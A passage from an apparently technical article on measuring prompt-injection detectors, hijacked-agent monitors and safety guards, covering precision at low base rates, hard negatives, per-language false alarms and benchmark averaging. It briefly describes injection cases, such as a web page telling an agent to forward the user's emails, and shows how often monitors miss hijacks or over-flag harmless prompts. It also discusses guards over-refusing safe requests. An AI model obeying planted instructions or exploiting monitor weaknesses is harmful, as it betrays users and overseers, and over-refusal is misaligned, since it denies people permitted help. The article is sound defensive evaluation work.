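| 10% | 170 | 90 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 107 | 99 | 0.075 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 100 | 0.008 | 125 |

The number of alerts hardly changes between 1% and 0.1%, because nearly all of them are false in both cases.

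This classifier is not trivial, even though its precision is only 0.075. A coin flip or an "always unsafe" rule would have a precision of 0.01 at the same prevalence, so the inputs the guard flags are over seven times as likely to be harmful as a typical input. A precision of 0.075 might be good enough if a flag sends the input to a slower and more careful check, but it is too low if a flag locks a customer out.

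### The likelihood ratio that a target precision requires

The same calculation can run backwards, from the precision an operator wants to the classifier it would take. If a share α of alerts should be genuine, the posterior odds must be α/(1−α). By the odds rule these equal the prior odds times LR+, so

required LR+ = α(1−π) / [(1−α)π]

Pollanen calls this the likelihood ratio wall. For half of the alerts to be correct at 1% prevalence, a classifier needs a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.01), or 99. The bound follows from Bayes' theorem alone, so it applies to any classifier, including a human judge. Pollanen's subject is violent re-arrest, with base rates of 2% to 5%. For half of the flags to be correct at those rates, the LR+ must be between 19 and 49, well above what current tools achieve.

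Dividing recall by the required LR+ gives the highest FPR an operator can accept. For a guard with a recall of 0.80:

| Prevalence π | LR+ for half-true alerts | Highest FPR | LR+ for 90% true alerts | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8.9% | 81 | 0.99% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.81% | 891 | 0.090% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.080% | 8,991 | 0.009% |

Rates this low are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.08%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 harmless examples with no false alarms, which is more examples than many test sets contain in total.

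### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues measured the problem on detectors for hijacked agents. Their main test used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent records from five domains, including banking and email. The test portion had 831 attacked records and 825 harmless ones. An alert would send the session to an analyst. The team fixed the detectors' thresholds on training data and projected the results to attack rates between 1% and 10%.

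Three of the detectors don't use the text of a session. The simplest is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool outputs. The second adds counts of the agent's calls to each tool. The third is a small recurrent network that processes the tool calls in order. The team also ran AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta and used to have a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request.

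| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

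The second detector has an AUROC of 0.879, which would look respectable in most papers. Its precision is 0.80 on the test records, half of which are attacks. But in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, it would catch about 15 and raise 188 false alerts, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.004.

Using a much newer language model for AlignmentCheck didn't help here. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught slightly more attacks than Llama 3.3 but flagged nearly a third of the harmless sessions.

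One detector, a word-frequency classifier, did keep a high precision. It flagged none of the 825 harmless records, which implies a precision of at least 0.77 at a 2% attack rate. But it had learned wording that came from how the benchmark was generated, so the projection would be worthless for real sessions.

### Prompt injections from 90:10 to 999:1

Shire and Kim report a similar drop for much stronger detectors. They fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, to recognise prompt injections. On a test set in which 53% of prompts were injections, the F1 scores were 0.988 and 0.983. They then calculated the precision at three ratios of harmless prompts to injections:

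| Harmless to injected | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The three numbers in each column come from a single LR+, which the odds rule recovers. For DeBERTa-v3, the posterior odds at 90:10 are 0.893/0.107, or 8.3, and multiplying by 9 gives an LR+ of 75. The other two rows also give 75. DistilBERT's LR+ is about 39.

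DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT have almost identical F1 scores, but a flag from DeBERTa-v3 is nearly twice as strong evidence of an injection. Its FPR on this test set is about 1.3%, half that of DistilBERT, which nearly halves the number of alerts someone has to read when injections are rare.

### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Precision at one threshold is enough for a guard that is already in use. To compare detectors across thresholds, an evaluator can recompute average precision (AP) as if the test set had a different prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* at Worldline, a payments company, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change greatly from day to day. "Calibration" here means adjusting the metric to a reference prevalence π₀, not making a model's probabilities accurate.

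Moving from the test set's prevalence π to π₀ multiplies the number of harmless examples per harmful one by a weight w. The false positives per true positive grow by the same factor, so

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), with w = π(1−π₀) / [π₀(1−π)]

This is the earlier precision formula with π₀ in place of π. Like ordinary AP, calibrated AP averages the precision at each harmful example. A random scorer gets a calibrated AP of about π₀ at any test-set prevalence.

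The ten prompts used earlier to draw the ROC and precision-recall curves had harmful prompts at ranks 1, 3 and 6, and an AP of 0.72. For a reference prevalence of 1%, w is 0.3 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.7), or 42.4. The three precisions become:

- rank 1, with one true positive and no false ones: 1.00
- rank 3, with two true positives and one false: 2/(2 + 42.4) = 0.045
- rank 6, with three true positives and three false: 3/(3 + 127.3) = 0.023

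Their average, the calibrated AP, is 0.36, against a baseline of 0.01. Nearly all of it comes from the top-ranked prompt. If a harmless prompt had swapped places with that one, ordinary AP would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.56, but calibrated AP would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.03. Seven harmless prompts are far too few to measure an FPR near zero, and the formula cannot make up for that. Even with hundreds of harmless records, Abbasi and colleagues did not calculate calibrated AP for attack rates below 1%.

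An older method was to delete harmful examples at random until the test set had the desired prevalence, repeat this many times and average the results. Siblini and colleagues tried both this method and the formula on a set of card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and got nearly the same values. The formula is quicker and uses every example. Abbasi and colleagues had earlier reduced the number of attacks instead, and their confidence interval at a 2% attack rate was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

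The choice of π₀ can change which detector scores best. On four datasets where fewer than 1% of examples were positive, Siblini and colleagues found that AP calibrated to 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AP. Among the detectors of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 has a higher AUROC than the ten-feature detector (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower calibrated AP at a 2% attack rate (0.089 against 0.152). AlignmentCheck evidently gives some harmless sessions very high scores, and those errors matter most when attacks are rare.

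### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Another option is to choose a tolerable FPR and report the recall at that FPR. That recall doesn't depend on the prevalence in the test set, and it describes the part of the ROC curve that a guard would use. A random scorer has 1% recall at a 1% FPR, which gives a simple baseline.

Jacob and colleagues built a benchmark of ordinary chat requests, application prompts and prompt injections. They used about 24,000 examples to compare their detector, PromptShield, with five earlier ones.

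| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

Of the earlier detectors, Meta's PromptGuard had clearly the best AUROC, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% FPR. PromptGuard was ahead at 0.1%, so the best detector at a low FPR depends on the exact rate, and the evaluator has to say which rate matters. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.705 but caught 2.0% of attacks at a 1% FPR, only twice what a random scorer would catch.

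A 1% FPR limits LR+ to 100 even if recall is perfect. PromptShield has 94.8% recall at this FPR, which gives a precision of 0.49 at 1% prevalence. Moving to a 0.1% FPR lowers its recall by almost a third but raises precision to 0.87. At 0.1% prevalence, precision at that stricter threshold would be 0.40.

These recalls are somewhat optimistic, because Jacob and colleagues set each threshold on the same data they tested on. They acknowledge this and recommend separate validation data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a later comparison of prompt-injection detectors for agents, also sets its thresholds on the harmless examples it tests and notes that this favours the detectors. The problem is worse with small sets, such as that paper's set of 339 clean tool outputs, where the three or four highest scores decide where a 1% threshold falls. Even with fresh data, a threshold that flags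 two of 200 harmless prompts is compatible with a true FPR of up to 3.6%.

The detection rate also depends on which attacks and harmless texts the test includes. At a 1% FPR, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of attacks on this benchmark, whereas Meta had reported 71% on its own data.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) found equally low recalls on a pool of several prompt-injection datasets. At a 1% FPR, the detectors it tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and the lowest figure is no better than a random scorer's. Some of these detectors had a high area under the precision-recall curve, partly because 88.2% of the pooled examples were attacks, so even a random scorer would get about 0.88 on that metric.

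Some papers instead report the area under the part of the ROC curve below a chosen FPR, which is harder to check. Shire and Kim give DeBERTa-v3 a partial area of 0.850 below a 10% FPR, and a recall of 0.984 at a 1% FPR. Recall can't fall as the FPR rises, so the average recall between 0 and 10% must be at least 0.886, which is above the reported 0.850. The common rescaling of partial area would put the minimum higher still. The two figures can't describe the same curve, so the paper's finding that DistilBERT does better at low FPRs needs checking before anyone relies on it.

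### What every projection assumes

All these calculations rely on the precision formula's assumption that only the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs changes, not the makeup of either group.

Tehabsim and colleagues' test of the MTK detector on prompts from real users shows how large the error can be when that assumption fails. On Llama 2, with a threshold set for a 5% FPR, the detector caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types. Those rates give a projected precision of 0.16 at 1% prevalence. The actual FPR on the real users' harmless prompts was 23.6%, which lowers the projected precision to 0.04. In the study of hijacked agents, changing only the mix of harmless inputs also moved precision at a 2% attack rate between 0.039 and 0.117.

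The harmful prompts can change too, and may do so at the same time as prevalence. If someone publishes a new jailbreak and thousands of people try it, harmful prompts become more common and more alike. The guard's recall then depends mostly on whether it catches that one jailbreak.

Calibrated precision can help an operator notice such changes. Siblini and colleagues suggest tracking it over time at a fixed π₀. If ordinary precision falls while calibrated precision holds steady, harmful inputs have probably just become rarer. If both fall, the inputs or the detector's behaviour have changed, and the operator may need a new threshold or a retrained model. Calculating both requires labels for a sample of recent traffic.

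### Reporting a range

When harmful inputs are rare, precision is almost proportional to prevalence, so overestimating prevalence tenfold makes precision look nearly ten times too high. *PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of 0.349 for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, at an assumed prevalence of 8%. If the true prevalence were 0.8%, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.047. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between those two rates for misbehaving agents.

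Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating results at several prevalences, for example from 1% to 10%. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest prevalence an operator expects as a worst case. For prompt injections, the range should probably extend to 0.1% or below, as Shire and Kim's does, if the test set has enough harmless examples to support it.

Some conclusions hold across the whole range. If one guard has a higher LR+ than another at their chosen thresholds, it has the higher precision at every prevalence. Whether its alerts are mostly true does depend on prevalence, and the required LR+ formula gives the point where that changes. Alerts are half true when

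π = 1 / (1 + LR+)

The prevalence at which half of the alerts would be true is 11% for the running example, 20% for the detector of hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.879, and 1.3% for Shire and Kim's DeBERTa-v3. An operator who doesn't know the exact rate of attacks may still be confident that it is well below 11%, and therefore that most of the running example's alerts would be false.

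## Choosing harmless examples and reporting false alarms by group

Every projection of precision starts from a false-positive rate (FPR), which depends on both the detector and the harmless examples used to test it. Using a different set of harmless prompts can therefore change the FPR a great deal, even when the detector stays the same.

### Ordinary traffic, hard negatives and failed attacks

Ordinary traffic is whatever an application receives when nobody is attacking it. A random sample of it gives the best estimate of how many false alarms an operator will see. But most ordinary texts are easy to classify, so a detector that just flags texts containing the word "ignore" can still get a low false positive rate.

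Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic, wording or form, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They test whether a detector responds to harm or to the words that usually accompany it. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong even if they block realistic harmless prompts. Whoever builds the test decides how difficult the hard negatives are, so the false positive rate on them does not estimate the rate in actual use.

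An attack fails if, for example, a web page tells an agent to forward the user's emails and the agent carries on with its task. Whether a failed attack counts as harmless depends on what the detector is meant to detect. A detector that scores incoming documents should flag the page, but one that looks for hijacked sessions should not flag the session. Failed attacks test whether a detector can distinguish attempts from successes, but they don't measure how often it raises false alarms on users whom nobody is attacking. Failed attacks can be very common. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant, fewer than 1% of the submissions in either phase fully succeeded.

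### One detector, three precisions

In their study of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the choice of harmless examples matters. Their logistic regression on ten features and tool counts, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, catches 77.1% of attacks at its fixed threshold. The table gives its results against different harmless records. The precision for failed attacks and the likelihood ratios were calculated from the published rates.

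| Harmless records | FPR | LR+ | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 6.5 | 0.117 |
| Mixed pool, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 4.0 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 2.0 | 0.039 |
| Failed attacks only | 21.8% | 3.5 | 0.067 |

Replacing ordinary records with hard negatives cuts precision to a third. Lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would have the same effect. The middle figure of 0.076 is no more correct than the others, because it assumes that 27% of the harmless records are hard negatives. That share comes from what AgentDrift released, which was 4,000 ordinary records and 1,500 hard negatives.

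Using failed attacks as the harmless examples can change the results even more. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of hijacked records, in 94.7% of failed attacks and in no ordinary record. A rule that searches for those strings separates hijacked records from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but its LR+ against failed attacks is 1.05, because it detects planted instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them. AlignmentCheck judges the agent's actions, and it separates hijacked records from failed attacks much better. It flagged 88% of hijacked records and 6% of failed attacks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 90% and 21% with Llama 3.3.

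AUROC also depends on the harmless records. The logistic regression, trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, had an AUROC of 0.473 against ordinary records, which is no better than chance. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless records raised the AUROC to 0.626. It rose because the detector happened to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary records, although the detector was no better than before at telling hijacked sessions from ordinary ones.

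### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure false alarms and missed injections side by side. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts for training, choosing thresholds and ordinary testing. Five further "stress sets" each test one possible weakness:

- The hard-benign set has 1,472 harmless prompts, mostly about security, system prompts or instructions. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of chatbot prompts, and the team wrote the other 600.
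- The obfuscated set has 405 attacks with disguised spelling or hidden characters.
- The balanced-subtype set has 2,297 prompts and covers six types of attack in roughly similar numbers.
- The domain-shift set has 2,000 prompts, half of them attacks, from medicine, law, finance and programming.
- The structural-shift set has 1,998 prompts, half of them attacks. The team wrapped each prompt in the data format JSON, buried it in other text or gave it a prefix that imitates a system prompt.

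The hard-benign set contains no attacks and the obfuscated set contains only attacks, so results from either set alone cannot identify a classifier that gives every input the same label.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main collection: a logistic regression on word frequencies, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They also tested two public injection classifiers, one from ProtectAI and one from a project called DeBERTa-PI, and two broader safety models from Meta. All results below use the default thresholds. For the four public models, the ordinary FPR can be calculated from their F1, recall and the test set's prevalence of 53%.

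| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, ordinary | FPR, public security prompts | FPR, team's security prompts | FPR, structural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 5% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 45% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
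| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | under 1% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 6% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 but flags almost a third of the harmless security prompts from public collections. DeBERTa-PI flags every harmless prompt in the structural-shift set, so its LR+ there cannot exceed 1. The two Meta models raise fewer false alarms than the trained detectors on the hard-benign set, but they catch only 37% and 42% of ordinary attacks. Both have an F1 below the 0.69 that a classifier would get by labelling every prompt unsafe.

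Shire and Kim also tried a simple list of suspicious phrases. It flagged 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and none of the harmless prompts, so its LR+ is infinite. It also flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. With those as the harmless examples, its LR+ is 0.15, so a flag would be evidence that the prompt is harmless. People who discuss prompt injection apparently use the listed phrases more often than these attackers did.

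Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three trained detectors, and in five training runs none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public security prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3 and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-frequency model. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.9 or more and 63% a score of 0.1 or less, so raising the threshold through the middle of the range removes very few false alarms.

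The result does depend on the F1 target, which requires a recall of at least 0.905. Shire and Kim also chose thresholds using the labels of the hard-benign prompts, which no operator could do. This let DistilBERT lower its FPR on the whole hard-benign set to 5%, but its recall fell to 0.79, which some operators would accept.

Testing only on the team's own prompts would have overstated the benefit of training on hard negatives. After the team added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data, DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The combined FPR fell from 38% to 18%, which doesn't describe either group. FPR also varied among the public sources. Before the extra training, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly-15K. Three-quarters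 of the public prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the overall public rate of 31.4% mostly reflects that collection.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test of whether chatbots refuse safe requests because they look like unsafe ones, and attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the prompts as contrasting pairs, in which a safe prompt with a sensitive keyword, such as "kill a process", has an unsafe counterpart.

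Researchers use XSTest in two ways that give different numbers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses WildGuard to measure how often a chatbot refuses the 250 safe prompts. Researchers who evaluate guards count how many of those prompts the guard flags. Researchers should say which of these they mean by "over-refusal".

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, has an FPR of 4.8% on XSTest and misses 3.0% of the unsafe prompts. For the five baselines, it gives precision, recall and F1 but no FPR. Readers can still work out the number of false alarms because XSTest's class sizes are known. Arbiter flagged 12 safe prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 and Llama Guard 4 flagged 17. Arbiter has the best F1 because it missed only 6 unsafe prompts, compared with 40 for Llama Guard 3. But XSTest was designed to measure false alarms, and Llama Guard 3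 had fewer of them than Arbiter, although a difference of four prompts could be due to chance.

The class sizes can also be used to spot an impossible result. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its model refused 58.44% of all XSTest prompts and 0.00% of the safe ones. A model that refused no safe prompts could refuse at most the 200 unsafe ones, or 44.4% of the 450. The reported 58.44% matches 263 refusals, so the model must have refused at least 63 of the 250 safe prompts. Its "unsafe compliance rate" of 41.33% matches 186 of all 450 prompts, so the evaluation seems to have counted every prompt as unsafe. If so, the 0.00% was calculated with no prompts labelled safe.

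A guard can do well on one set of hard negatives and badly on another. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guards on XSTest and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest, at 0.95. With 200 unsafe prompts, that F1 allows at most 23 false alarms among the 250 safe ones, or 9%. On PHTest, WildGuard flagged 23%. IBM's Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72% of PHTest, although its F1 of 0.80 on XSTest looks reasonable. ShieldGemma-27B did best on PHTest, flagging only 2%. But its F1 on XSTest was 0.41, well below the 0.62 a classifier would get by labelling every prompt unsafe, so it did well on PHTest largely because it flagged very little of anything.

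### NotInject

NotInject serves the same purpose for prompt-injection detectors. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in injection datasets than in harmless ones. A language model and three human raters narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing them, which the team checked by hand. NotInject has 339 prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

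NotInject has no harmful prompts, so accuracy on it has no fixed chance level. A classifier that always answers "safe" scores 100%, one that always answers "unsafe" scores 0%, and one that flags prompts at random at rate q scores 1−q. Li and Liu describe four public detectors with accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing at 50%, but an accuracy of 60% only means an FPR of 40%. Readers also need a detector's recall on attacks to tell whether it is guessing.

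The same problem affects Li and Liu's overall score, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts, on attacks and on NotInject. "Always safe" would get 100%, 0% and 100%, which averages 67%. Their detector averaged just over 83%, and they report that it beat the best earlier open-source detector by 30.8%. That earlier detector therefore scored lower than "always safe" would, whether the 30.8% means percentage points or a relative gain.

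Results from 2026 show far fewer false alarms. Lek and colleagues found that, as the number of trigger words rose from one to three, the FPR rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite Guardian, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard. Their own guard flagged nothing. Each percentage comes from 113 prompts, so WildGuard went from one false alarm to three, which is not evidence of a trend. Granite Guardian went from two to twelve. These guards are meant to detect harmful requests in general, and NotInject doesn't measure how many injections they would catch.

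NotInject is also useful for checking whether a change to a detector adds false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one component to a rule-based system raised false alarms from 3 to 13 of the 339 prompts. The new component treated groups of words as synonyms, so it flagged harmless requests to "show" someone the "instructions" for something.

### A near-constant classifier inside a good average

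Averaging over users can hide differences as much as averaging over topics can. *HaloGuard 1.0* breaks down its results on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages made largely from translated English prompts. The table shows the results for the smaller model, HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B, with likelihood ratios calculated from the two error rates.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | LR+ | F1 |
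|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 4.4 | 0.86 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% | 4.1 | 0.86 |

In the Indic group the guard flags over two-thirds of harmless prompts, although the averages look like the English results. A flag there multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by only 1.4. The error rates and F1 scores imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, so a classifier that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.60, not far below the guard's 0.66. The guard is not quite a constant classifier, because the few prompts it lets through are much less likely to be harmful than the rest (its LR− is 0.18).

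The average hides this because it gives each language equal weight. The published averages fit only if "Indic" means Hindi alone and "Southeast Asian" means Thai alone. An average weighted by traffic could hide the problem even more. If 2% of harmless prompts were in Hindi and the rest in English, the overall FPR would be 23.0%, compared with 22.1% for English alone.

In its discussion, *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these groups with an English FPR of 4.3% and concludes that every other group does much worse than English. But that figure comes from seven other benchmarks, and the English FPR on PolyGuardPrompts is 22.1%. Compared with 22.1%, the European group does better, the Arabic-script group and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group are about level, and only the Southeast Asian and Indic groups are much worse. The two English figures also show that the same guard can have very different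 FPRs on different harmless prompts in one language.

The report's explanation for the poor Hindi and Thai results does not fit its data either. It says the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples in training, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But the shares for Arabic-script languages (27.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) were smaller, and the guard works much better in those languages. Model size does not explain much of the problem, since the 4B version still flags 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts.

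### Do hard negatives exaggerate false alarms?

A developer could fairly complain that nobody's traffic looks like PIDS-Bench or NotInject. Shire and Kim agree that their stress sets do not predict the FPR in use. For that, an operator also needs h, the share of harmless traffic that resembles the hard negatives:

FPR in use = h · FPR(hard) + (1−h) · FPR(ordinary)

DeBERTa-v3 has an FPR of 31.4% on the public security prompts and 1.2% on ordinary ones, so its FPR in use would be 1.5% if the share of security prompts, h, is 1%, 2.8% if h is 5% and 7.3% if h is 20%. A recipe site might have an h below 1%, and a security company's help desk might have one above 20%. Even at 5%, the security prompts would cause more than half of all false alarms, and the people who send them would face a much higher false alarm rate than the overall FPR.

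Hard negatives are better than ordinary traffic for finding out what a detector has learned. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) inserted a single word common in attacks into harmless text. Refusals rose by 40–50%, both for models trained to resist attacks and for separate guards, while matched control words had no such effect. A sample of ordinary traffic could show that a guard makes mistakes, but would seldom show the cause so clearly.

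Artificial hard negatives do not always give a higher FPR than public prompts, either. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 41.0% of the PIDS-Bench team's own prompts and 8.3% of the public ones, but DeBERTa-PI and Llama Guard 3-1B flagged more of the public ones. Training on similar examples can also give a very low FPR that does not carry over to other people's prompts, as happened when Shire and Kim added their 419 examples. The same concern applies to Li and Liu's detector, because they trained it on harmless sentences made in the same way as NotInject, with the same language model writing each sentence around one, two or three suspect words.

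Some "harmless" examples may also really be harmful, which would inflate the false positive rate (FPR). Shire and Kim checked 200 of their hard-benign prompts and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second annotator, who did not see the original labels, agreed on 199 of the 200 judgments. Errors that rare cannot explain an FPR of 31%. Mislabelling is a greater concern in sets without such a check, because hard negatives are chosen to be close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

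Evaluators should therefore report both rates and label them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the mix of harmless examples used to calculate each precision figure and giving the false positive rate for each group. For DeBERTa-v3, those rates would be 1.2% on ordinary prompts, 31.4% on security prompts from public collections and 48.1% on security prompts the team wrote, all at the same threshold and reported next to the recall.

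## Comparing and averaging scores across datasets

Guard papers usually summarise their results in one table, with a row for each guard, a column of F1 scores for each dataset and an average at the end. *HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, has a typical one. It compares guards with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on seven sets of prompts, but includes no trivial classifier. The table below adds one, "always unsafe", as the last row. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100, as is usual in guard papers.

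| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis | Simple-SafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 67.8 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 88.9 | 80.7 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 72.9 | 80.5 | 54.3 | 71.6 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 98.5 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
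| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 65.1 | 66.5 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 69.5 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68.9 | 68.8 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 83.5 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 100 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 84.5 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 | 92.1 |
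| "Always unsafe" | 22.5 | 47.4 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 67 to 89 | 100 | 100 | 67 to 70 |

### Where the "always unsafe" row comes from

Each entry in the last row is the F1 floor, 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of the test set that is harmful. The shares come from these counts:

| Test set | Prompts | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 522 | 31.1% |
| Aegis | 359 | not given | 50% to 80% assumed |
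| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 1,059 | 53.9% |
| ToxicChat, labelled by people | 2,853 | 362 | 12.7% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| HarmBench | 239 | 239 | 100% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 754 | 44.4% |

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of six of these sets but not their harmful counts, which is why Aegis has a range. *WildGuard* (2024) breaks down WildGuardTest by type of harm, and the rows add up to 754 harmful and 945 benign prompts. The HarmBench scores in HaloGuard's table all match a whole number of prompts caught out of 239 harmful ones, which fits a set with no harmless prompts.

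The floor depends on which subset an evaluator used. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports 1,964 rows in the full Aegis 2.0 test set, but 36 of them contain only the word "REDACTED" and 219 repeat a prompt from the training data. Removing those rows leaves 1,709, of which 52.8% are harmful, and lowers the floor slightly to 69.1. The choice of subset matters more for ToxicChat, where 7.1% of the full dataset, including texts that nobody read, is toxic and the floor is 13.3 instead of 22.5.

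Using different subsets of a dataset also affects comparisons within a column. The HaloGuard paper's scores for other guards match those in the 2025 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the decimal. HaloGuard's own two rows are therefore comparable with the rest only if its team used the same subsets and labels.

ShieldGemma's average of 70.0 is at most about three points above that of "always unsafe", and would be below it if more than 79% of the Aegis prompts were harmful. But ShieldGemma is not a constant classifier. It scores far above the floor on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, and it scores badly elsewhere because it misses a lot of harm. Llama Guard 4's average is six to nine points above that of "always unsafe", and the other guards' averages are all at least 12 points above it.

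### Test sets with only harmful prompts

Two of the seven columns come from single-class test sets. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) introduced 100 prompts in five areas of harm, and HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing attacks on chatbots. With no harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, so precision is 1 for any guard that flags anything. F1 then depends only on recall, R:

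F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and therefore R = F1 / (2 − F1)

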